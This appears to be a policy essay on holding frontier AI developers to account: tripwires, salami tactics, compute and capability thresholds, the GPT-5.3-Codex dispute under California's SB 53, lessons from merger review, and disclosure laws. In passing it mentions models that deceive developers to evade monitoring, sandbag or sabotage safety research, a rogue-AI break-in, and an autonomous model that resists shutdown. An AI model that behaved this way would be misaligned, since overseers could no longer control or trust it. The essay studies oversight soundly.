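| Weak enforcement | States do not expect consequences for violations | Possible |
| Geopolitical change | More countries matter, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

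The pathways reinforce one another. For example, algorithmic progress matters more if many chips are untraceable, because their owners can train stronger models unobserved. All three pathways that involve dangerous models get the worst rating, which is why Barnett wants to prevent such models from being trained, not just released. A report Barnett cites on stopping a dangerous autonomous model discusses measures as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and Barnett thinks even these might not work.

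None of the political pathways gets the worst rating. Barnett apparently expects that governments could, at some sacrifice, win back public support or resist company lobbying, but could not take back a dangerous model or a discovery.

Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, learn what developers' models can do, and begin US-China talks. These steps would not halt AI development, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little. But the paper doesn't estimate the cost of tracking every advanced chip or of limiting sales to small buyers.

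The argument is weakest on timing. Barnett concedes that there are no clear "points of no return", since nobody knows how many untraceable chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, and concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable if acting early has few drawbacks. But the same argument would have applied five years ago and will apply five years from now, so it can't show that governments will soon lose the chance to act, or rule out that they have already lost part of it.

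The assumption about existing models may also be wrong. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. By 2026 developers were using models for much of their AI research, and some of these models may meet the definition. If so, governments would need to monitor the use of models as well as their training, which Barnett says might be prohibitively difficult.

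Barnett also argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish violations elsewhere. But governments often want an outcome without being willing to fight for it.

Finally, a deployment is hard to undo partly because rival states would have to be convinced of the reversal. China would want proof that an American company had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, and no method can provide it. An American authority could settle for the company no longer selling the model or using it for research. Inspectors and employees could give the authority fairly good evidence of whether the company had complied, even if a hidden copy survived. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, a national authority is therefore likely to lose the will to reverse the deployment before it loses the ability.

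## Tripwires, and steps taken just short of them

The sooner an authority learns of a deployment and responds, the less it has to undo. A tripwire is meant to settle in advance how officials will detect a developer's step and how they will respond, so that they don't have to rely on luck to notice it or start debating the response afterward.

### How a small garrison is supposed to deter

The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to hold the city, but its loss would have angered American voters and made allies doubt other US promises. A Soviet leader who foresaw this would expect an attack on the city to start a war with the United States, not just a fight over Berlin.

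A treaty alone is easier to escape than a commitment backed by tripwire troops, because a government can reinterpret a clause more easily than it can explain away the deaths of its own soldiers. France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 despite their alliance, and the United States wrote its main alliance treaties after 1945 so that each member could decide what help to send.

A tripwire garrison was there to commit the United States to respond if the Soviet army crossed a border. As Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1961, nobody needed the garrison to learn that the army had crossed. Internal use of an AI model may leave no visible trace, so an AI tripwire has to reveal that a developer has crossed a line before it can commit anyone to respond.

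### Do token forces work?

Altman thinks tripwires are "often the best policy tool" against faits accomplis. In his view, a clear statement of policy is not enough, and a threat that deters an all-out attack may not deter a small grab. He considers it a serious weakness that Japan has no troops on the Senkaku Islands, which it controls and China claims. A tripwire works only while it is in place. He warns that China could take one of the Spratly Islands without firing a shot when bad weather forces the occupants to leave.

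His support comes with reservations. Deploying a tripwire can provoke the other side, and can even be a fait accompli itself. An ally's troops may not be enough to deter an attack, and the risk and expense of using American troops may not be justified.

The political scientist Dan Reiter is much more sceptical. In an earlier study with a colleague, he examined three attempts at deterrence in which the defender had deployed different numbers of troops.

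| Case | Defender's troops in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1949 | Up to 20,000 Americans, by North Korea's estimate | Stalin refused to support an invasion |
| South Korea, 1950 | A few hundred Americans | Stalin approved, and North Korea invaded |
| Belgium, 1914 | No British troops | Germany invaded |

When the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked for Soviet support in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. The number was discouraging because it was large compared with South Korea's own army of about 60,000 men. Most of the Americans then left. Kim came back with a promise of victory within days, and Stalin agreed in April 1950, insisting on speed so that the Americans would have no time to react. The few American troops still in the South did not deter him, because he expected the war to be over before reinforcements arrived.

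German generals reasoned similarly in 1914. They assumed Britain would enter the war, but too late to save Belgium and France. The deaths of a few British soldiers would only have brought on an intervention the generals already expected. A British force large enough to delay the German army at the fortress city of Liège might have changed their plans, which depended on crossing Belgium quickly.

The study also questions the Berlin example. Archives opened since Schelling wrote contain no sign that Stalin in 1948, or Khrushchev later, intended to invade West Berlin, so there may have been no attack for the garrison to deter. Soldiers' deaths also do not always lead to a larger war. The United States eventually withdrew from Lebanon after the Beirut bombing of 1983 and from Somalia after the fighting in Mogadishu in 1993. Survey experiments have given mixed results on whether such deaths make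 the public want to fight.

The Korean comparison is the most useful part of this evidence, because the attacker, the defender and the territory were the same in both years. But the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Communists won China's civil war that autumn, so Stalin had other reasons to feel bolder. Belgium is weaker evidence against small garrisons, because Britain had no garrison there.

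All three cases also concern the invasion of a whole country, which Altman would class as brute force. Stalin and the German generals hoped to win a war before help came, whereas a state attempting a fait accompli in Altman's sense hopes to avoid war. A token force could easily fail to stop the first kind of attacker and still discourage the second, so the study weakens Altman's claim less than it first appears to.

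Reiter (2025), in *Tripwire Force Deployments*, asks whether governments want tripwires. He finds that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not send small contingents to Europe in order to commit themselves to fight. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials saw that troop deaths might draw them into an unwanted war, so they took steps to make such deaths less likely. Legislators have a similar reason to avoid automatic penalties for AI developers, since a harmless model might trigger one. They can instead let an authority decide case by case, but a developer can then hope that the authority will not act.

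Slack's dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) argues that a small force does commit the defender to respond, because every government understands how nationalism would make its citizens react to an attack on their soldiers. The threat is credible only if the defender can send a larger force afterwards. Even then, an attacker may turn to weaker methods that do not trigger the tripwire.

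Chad, one of the dissertation's cases, shows both effects. French troops left the country in 1980, and Libya helped its Chadian allies take the capital that December. In 1983 France sent troops back and drew a red line across the desert. Libya and its allies mostly stayed north of the line, but Libya tightened its hold there.

Slack and Reiter disagree about whether the deaths of its soldiers commit a government to fight, but they agree that a small force achieves little without strength behind it. The AI equivalent of such an unsupported force would be a notice sent to an office with no staff to read it and no power to act on it, since a developer could send the notice and carry on.

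### Getting past a line without crossing it

Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child who is forbidden to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and dangles his feet in it. If his parents allow that, he stands up, then wades around at the same depth, then goes a little deeper. No step is much worse than the one his parents have just allowed.

The name "salami tactics" came later, and *Salami Tactics* traces it to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to slice off parts of their own party. The article defines the tactic by four features: a lasting rivalry, the use of faits accomplis, a limit on the size of each one, and the prospect of more. The tactic doesn't require a plan, because one success can create an opening for the next.

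One historical example is the American annexation of Florida. Settlers seized Baton Rouge, then part of Spanish West Florida, in September 1810, and President Madison claimed the area for the United States the next month. American troops took Mobile in 1813, and in 1819 Spain agreed to give up the rest. Spain was fighting Napoleon at home for part of this time and was in no position to start another war over a few thousand settlers.

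The settlers were useful partly because they were private citizens, so the government could deny responsibility for what they did. *Salami Tactics* advises defenders to expect such denials, along with assurances that each step is legitimate and will be the last. A company might similarly describe the wide use of a model as a "research preview", or blame a careless team if anyone objects. Such explanations are often true, which makes the false ones easier to believe. But they become less convincing if the steps are frequent or brazen, because the rival eventually recognizes a pattern.

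In his work on red lines, Altman argues that challengers are likely to aim such steps at grey areas, where they can make gains with less risk of war. He finds that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. This figure would be stronger evidence if he also reported what share of all disputed territory is grey. If most disputes are over such places, most land grabs will happen there whether or not the ambiguity helps.

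A challenger can also go around a red line without crossing it. South Asian Voices' *Advancing Without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, which applies Altman's theory to South Asia, distinguishes outflanking a red line from exploiting its grey areas. The Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 is a good example of outflanking. The Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, which the Soviet Union could have stopped only by shooting first.

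A line may therefore be vague, clear but easy to bypass by another route, or impossible to verify. Nuclear diplomacy shows how hard it is to avoid all these faults at once. In their study of red lines in nuclear non-proliferation, Altman and Miller list several places to draw one, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing it. Each gives a state that wants a bomb a different way to make progress with limited punishment.

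Iran's position in 2021 illustrates the choice. *A Redline for Iran* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) reported that Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, while weapons usually need 90%. Inspectors could measure the percentage, so a line at 90% would have been precise. But Iran could have stayed below it and still been only about a month from having enough material for a bomb. Building a deliverable weapon would have taken another year or two. A line against that work would have been closer to what the United States feared, but inspectors did not track the work, and it would have been much harder to detect.

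*Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) proposes using international law to make small hostile steps between states harder to take, rather than to justify punishment afterwards. For AI developers, this could mean requiring them to complete a test or file a form before each update, so that they could not save effort by dividing a large change into small ones.

### AI thresholds as tripwires

AI rules use four main kinds of threshold. They differ in how easy they are to measure and in how closely they track danger.

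| Threshold | Measure | Who notices a crossing | What follows automatically | Small steps that stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | The developer, which must tell the authority | In the EU, a duty to notify and a presumption of systemic risk | More efficient training, or longer running times afterwards |
| Tested capability | Scores on tests of hacking, biology and other skills | The developer's staff, and any outside testers | Safeguards promised in company policy | A model just under the pass mark, or tests without the tools that users will have |
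| Revenue | Sales in the previous calendar year | Accountants, tax officials and investors | In California, heavier duties the next year | Development paid for by investors, with few sales |
| Company framework | Whatever the company chose | The company, and outsiders who read its documents | Whatever the company promised, which is binding in California | Narrow readings of vague terms, or a change of wording |

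Training compute is the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶, to define a frontier model.

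The words "or of learning that it will" matter a great deal because a large run can cross the threshold within days. If a developer trained on 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (roughly the rate of a leading 2022 chip), the run would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 70 hours. Two weeks later it would have reached nearly six times the threshold. If the notice period started only at the crossing, the Commission would be notified when much of the training was over. But the developer of a planned run knows in advance that it will cross, so under the Act the Commission should receive notice earlier, perhaps before the run begins.

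A developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages, because the Act counts their combined compute. But the threshold does not fall as training methods improve. Even at the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, a developer could, a year later, match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission can partly close this gap by designating models below the threshold, but officials would first have to know that such a model exists and is unusually capable. Companies that modify someone else's model have more room, because under the Commission's guidelines they normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

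The threshold has a different weakness for the leading developers, whose main models now all cross it. The Commission learns from a notice that another large model is coming, but learns little about whether it is more dangerous than the last one.

**Tested capability** tracks the danger more closely but is harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a detailed example. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI cannot test that directly, so it instead tests whether the model can solve professional-level hacking puzzles, how consistently it breaks into web applications, and whether it can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network.

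GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first to reach OpenAI's passing mark on all three tests. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the puzzles follow set paths and the simulated network has no active defenders. It treated the model as High because it could not rule the rating out. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, though it did equally well on the puzzles and scored 87% on the web applications, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model can therefore be very close to the threshold in ability and still fall on the side with fewer safeguards.

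Test design can prevent some models from being wrongly judged to fall below a threshold. When OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed one, it counts a refusal as a successful answer, so that it doesn't mistake refusal for inability. But OpenAI also chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and revises both as models improve. A tripwire that depends on the results therefore needs someone outside the company who can repeat the tests.

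**Revenue** is the easiest of the four to verify and the least informative about a model. SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes that mark in February does not take on those duties until the following January, and a company with no product may never take them on. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars by the next year without selling anything. Such a developer would have lighter duties under SB 53 even if it trained a frontier model and kept it for its own research, where outsiders are least likely to hear of the model.

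**Company frameworks** let the developer choose where to draw the line. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check what the companies say about those practices. New York and Illinois have passed related laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53. A company can draw a more detailed line than a legislature would, and can move it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

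None of the four automatically triggers a government order to stop using a model. They mostly produce information or extra duties for the developer, and officials still have to decide what to do.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another gap. California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the hack did not trigger any disclosure rule. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Pho's (2026) *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state to extend it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

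### Six updates, none of them substantial

Many rules apply again when a developer changes a model enough. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but the law doesn't set a number for "substantially". The invented example below shows why the choice of what to compare the new version with matters more than the number.

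Suppose a developer must notify an authority of any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10 points or more. The authority has reviewed a version that scores 30 out of 100. The developer then updates the model every month.

| Update | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last reported version | Report due if gains are added up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 6 | No |
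| 2 | 44 | 8 | 14 | Yes |
| 3 | 49 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 58 | 9 | 14 | Yes |
| 5 | 65 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 6 | 73 | 8 | 15 | Yes |

If the rule compares each version with the one before, the developer never has to report anything. After six months the developer is using a model that scores 73, while the authority knows only about one that scores 30. If the rule compares each version with the last one reported, the authority receives three notices. The model in use can still score higher than the last one reported, but always by less than 10 points.

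Lowering the limit would help less than adding up the gains. With a limit of 6 points and the previous version as the comparison, the developer would have to report five of the six updates. It could avoid all of those reports by updating twice as often and halving each gain. Adding up the gains removes the benefit of smaller steps. It also works whatever the motive, so nobody has to prove that a company split up its gains deliberately.

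A cumulative rule still has weaknesses. It works only if the developer tests every version, including those it only uses internally. If repeated runs differ by a few points, the developer could pick a run that puts the gain at 9 instead of 11. A model could also become more dangerous in ways the test does not cover, for instance if the developer gives it new tools or lets it work for days without supervision. Adding a review at fixed intervals would catch some of these changes, though only after they had happened.

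### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The accusation concerned OpenAI's own rules, which the law requires it to follow (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk but did not appear to have put them in place before release.

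OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

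Critics were unconvinced. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, as it does for hacking. It applied the High cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it did not apply the autonomy safeguards, although it could not fully rule out autonomy either. This difference can reasonably be defended, because the model passed every substitute test for hacking and, by OpenAI's account, did not show autonomy on the autonomy tests.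 Still, OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests and interpreted the wording when the rule became inconvenient.

The sequence of events resembles a fait accompli because customers already had the model when outsiders first had a chance to dispute whether the safeguards were sufficient. But this does not establish that OpenAI attempted one. The company published its interpretation along with the model, and no public evidence shows that managers expected California to object and released the model to preempt the objection.

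In September the Midas Project went further, alleging at least three violations during the year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It assessed both models under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

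This second complaint is easier to check than the first, because anyone can see whether a published document includes a tier, but few outsiders can judge whether a model has long-range autonomy. A promise to publish a specific result is therefore a better tripwire than a promise to add safeguards if an ability appears, even though the safeguards matter more.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation of the February allegation. In late September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, but that was part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. No official finding about GPT-5.3-Codex was public by early December 2026.

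A violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million. That is 0.0025% of the $40 billion OpenAI raised in March 2025, so the fine is unlikely to influence how the company interprets an ambiguous rule. California could have more influence by requiring developers to settle such questions with the state before a release. A company that found two readings of its own rule would then have to follow the stricter one until an official chose between them.

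## Disclosure duties and waiting periods

Requiring a developer to notify an authority before taking a step gives the authority a better chance of stopping the step before the developer gains anything from it. If the authority doesn't stop it, it can at least start investigating sooner, while the model is still easy to withdraw. A failure to give notice is also easy to prove. Showing that a model is dangerous may take months, but officials who learn of a step need only check whether they received notice of it.

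### Before the step or after the damage

Disclosure duties differ mainly in timing. A developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong and gives advance notice before it takes a step. If only notice is required, the developer may go ahead as soon as it has sent it. A waiting period requires the developer to hold off for a fixed time after the notice.

Timing matters a great deal in the invented example of an authority with eight weeks to act. Withdrawing the model avoids harm worth 50 and costs 10 on the day of release, plus 5 for every week the model has been in use. Suppose the authority needs four weeks of tests after first learning of a model, and the developer takes as long as the law allows to report an incident.

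| When the authority hears of the model | Weeks in use when the tests end | Net gain from withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release, with a waiting period | 0 | 40 |
| On the day of release | 4 | 20 |
| 72 hours after an incident in the second week | 6.4 | 8 |
| 15 days after the same incident | 8.1 | −1 |

The incident happens at the end of the second week. With a 15-day deadline, the authority finishes its tests just after withdrawal stops being worthwhile. The waiting period matters as much as the notice. Without a waiting period, a developer could send a notice and release the model an hour later, and the authority would gain 20 instead of 40.

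A waiting period can also reassure the developer if it ends on a known date, after which the developer may proceed unless a court stops it.

### Midnight mergers

American merger control is the best-measured case of a notice requirement with a waiting period. The Clayton Act has restricted mergers that reduce competition since 1914, but for decades most companies did not have to notify the government before merging. Some closed legally doubtful deals quickly and quietly, then dragged out any lawsuit that followed. These "midnight mergers" were close to faits accomplis, because the buyer expected an objection and counted on the combined companies being hard to separate.

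Baer (1996), who ran the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) competition bureau, described the case that did most to change the law. El Paso Natural Gas was the only company supplying gas to California. When another pipeline company, Pacific Northwest, tried to sell gas there, El Paso bought it. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay". Giving it up took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million in profit for every year it kept the company, or about $170 million in all.

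The government won about 90% of its merger cases in that period, but the economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he studied. Only four turned out well, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. By the time a court ruled against a completed merger, the buyer had usually moved the staff, replaced the trademarks and combined the two companies' assets.

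In 1969 the FTC tried requiring notice of mergers without a waiting period. The programme proved inadequate because companies could still close a deal while officials were collecting information about it, and they had no reason to answer questions quickly.

Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size have had to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. If officials ask for more information, the wait is extended, and its end depends on when the companies supply it, so delay now hurts the companies. In 1995 Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, tried to buy half of its one possible competitor. The FTC found evidence that the threat of competition was already holding down prices, and it decided to go to court. The companies dropped the deal within months of proposing it.

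Baer chose both gas cases to defend a programme he helped run, so they are not a fair sample. A 2001 change in the law provided a better test.

### When smaller mergers became exempt

In February 2001, the size above which companies had to report a merger rose from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used this change to measure the effect of the duty to report. For the years 1994 to 2011, it compared mergers of the size that became exempt with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, it separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which are the most likely to reduce competition, from the others.

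The second comparison matters because mergers rise and fall with the economy. A boom in mergers of every kind, or in mergers between rivals of every size, would have appeared in the comparison groups too. The remaining change affected only rivals whose deals had become exempt.

The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018), except for the last row, which follows from the two rows above it.

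| | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Still reportable, 1994–2000 | Still reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices to the government | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 19 | 20 |

Officials could still investigate an exempt merger if they heard about it, and the law prohibited the same mergers as before. But investigations of exempt mergers fell by 90% relative to the number of mergers, while investigations of larger mergers continued at about the same rate.

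Mergers of both sizes became less common after 2001, but the newly exempt deals included about 324 more mergers a year between companies in the same industry than expected from the comparison groups. Officials had previously investigated only 160 mergers of this size a year, and blocked about 13 a year of any size. Even if every investigation had stopped a deal, the loss of those investigations would explain less than half of the increase. Wollmann concludes that nearly all of the increase came from companies responding to the lighter scrutiny, which suggests that the duty to report had been deterring such mergers.

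Wollmann could estimate how many companies the notice requirement had deterred, because they went ahead once it no longer applied to them. Altman, by contrast, could not count the seizures that deterrence prevented.

The result hardly changed when Wollmann left out the software industry or all mergers above $150 million. He also thought it unlikely that many companies had lowered their prices to stay under the limit, since the Act forbids this. But a later study, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found evidence that companies structured deals to fall just below the limit. Another study of the same reform, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also finds a shift toward deals within one industry. But it finds a shift toward larger deals too, which an exemption for small ones does not obviously explain.

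The evidence is weakest on whether the additional mergers caused more harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the exemption led to more mergers but points out that the data cannot separate harmful ones from useful ones. The industry categories are also very broad, so two companies in the same category may not compete. Wollmann acknowledged that he could not say whether the exemption had done more harm than good.

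His later work on kidney dialysis, summarised in *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers this objection. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use a clinic near home, and one purchase can give a company a local monopoly. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only around half of these changes. The FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in almost 90% of reported deals that would have left a market highly concentrated, but it almost never acted when such a deal was exempt from reporting, even if the deal created a monopoly.

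Exempt deals that greatly reduced competition harmed patients. Survival rates fell by two percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that making companies report every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of $2.1 billion for $10 million in extra government spending, though he leaves out the companies' filing costs. But notice helps only if officials recognise the harmful cases and act on them. Among hospitals, reported mergers seem to have raised prices about as much as unreported ones.

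### Where AI differs from mergers

A merger has a closing date, so it is clear what the companies must delay, but internal use of a model may begin with one researcher and spread gradually to others. A law would have to set a specific starting point, such as the day a developer gives its staff general access. Developers can identify that day, as Anthropic did when it published the date for Mythos Preview.

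A merger is also hard to hide for long because two companies, their lawyers and their banks know about it. Wollmann could count unreported mergers only because a commercial database had recorded them, and nobody keeps such a list of unreleased models. An authority could not easily check the notices it received against an outside source, so a developer that sent none would run less risk of being caught than a company hiding a merger.

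Officials who receive a merger notice can also act on it, because the Clayton Act gives them a standard for judging the deal and a court can stop it. California's and New York's AI laws require disclosure but give regulators no power to halt a deployment, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. An early report under these laws gives officials time to respond, but they may have few ways to do so.

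Waiting probably also costs AI developers more than it costs merging companies. A month matters little to companies that plan to stay merged for decades, but it may be a large part of a model's commercial life. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that, before the US government settled on a voluntary review of up to 30 days, industry representatives argued that a longer one would slow product releases.

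However, AI developers would file far fewer notices than the 3,087 that the merger agencies received in the 1996 fiscal year. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a small office could read everything they sent, provided it could hire people who understood it.

### What developers have to report

California, New York and the EU all require developers to report some things to an authority, but none makes them wait for an answer.

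| Rule | What the developer reports | When | To whom | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A description of a new model and its risk assessments | By the time of release | The public | No |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, this duty is only about internal use |
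| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The same office, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of internal risks | 72 hours for incidents, every three months for summaries | The state | Yes |
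| EU AI Act and code of practice | That a model has reached the compute threshold, or will | Within two weeks | The European Commission | Yes, if the developer will place the model on the EU market |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A detailed report on the model | When it goes on the market | The European Commission | Mostly no |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on severity | The European Commission and national authorities | Yes |

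The California entries come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Kwon and Casper compare SB 53's treatment of internal use with that of the other two.

California's release report offers the least warning. A developer may publish it "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials can learn of a model at the same time as its first customers. The quarterly summaries of internal risk arrive earlier in a model's life but not often enough. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a period that long could fit between two summaries. The law also doesn't require these summaries of risk assessments to list the models in use.

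The definition of an incident matters more than the 15-day deadline. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. One kind of incident requires no injury: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category could matter a good deal for internal use.

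New York requires a developer to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). That deadline would give an authority 12 more days to act than California's. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar transparency and risk management duties from January 2027. From 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state does (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An annual audit comes too late to stop a release, but a developer that expects one has more reason to report accurately during the year.

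The compute threshold in the EU AI Act gives officials the earliest notice, but the Act does not require developers to pause training while officials review it. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models in August 2026.

### Washington's 30 days

The US federal government has something closer to a waiting period, but companies choose whether to take part. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order states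 that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The maximum is 30 days, so a developer could offer three and still be taking part. The period also counts back from release, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. A full 30-day review before the announcement of Mythos Preview would have begun 12 days after Anthropic gave its staff general access.

The administration went through the framework with leading companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and asks for versions that are nearly ready to launch. It also cites an Axios report that a company would have to limit its own employees' access during the review.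 If so, the framework would interrupt internal use, which none of the state laws does, though only after the company had already had much of the benefit. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

The one advantage of secrecy is that developers cannot aim just below a threshold they do not know. But a company that was not at the meeting may not know that officials expect to hear from it, and could later truthfully say that it did not know. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

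The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to join. Developers may feel they have little choice but to join, because in June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in September, would make review compulsory by requiring developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release (Mills, 2026, in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

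### Who checks the reports

A report is useful only if the developer knows what its models are doing and describes it truthfully. In 2026 an outside review by METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. A company with such gaps may fail to report an incident because it did not notice it.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But Kwon and Casper point out that the state has no independent way to verify what it receives. The employees who ran the tests are best placed to spot a false report.

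The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

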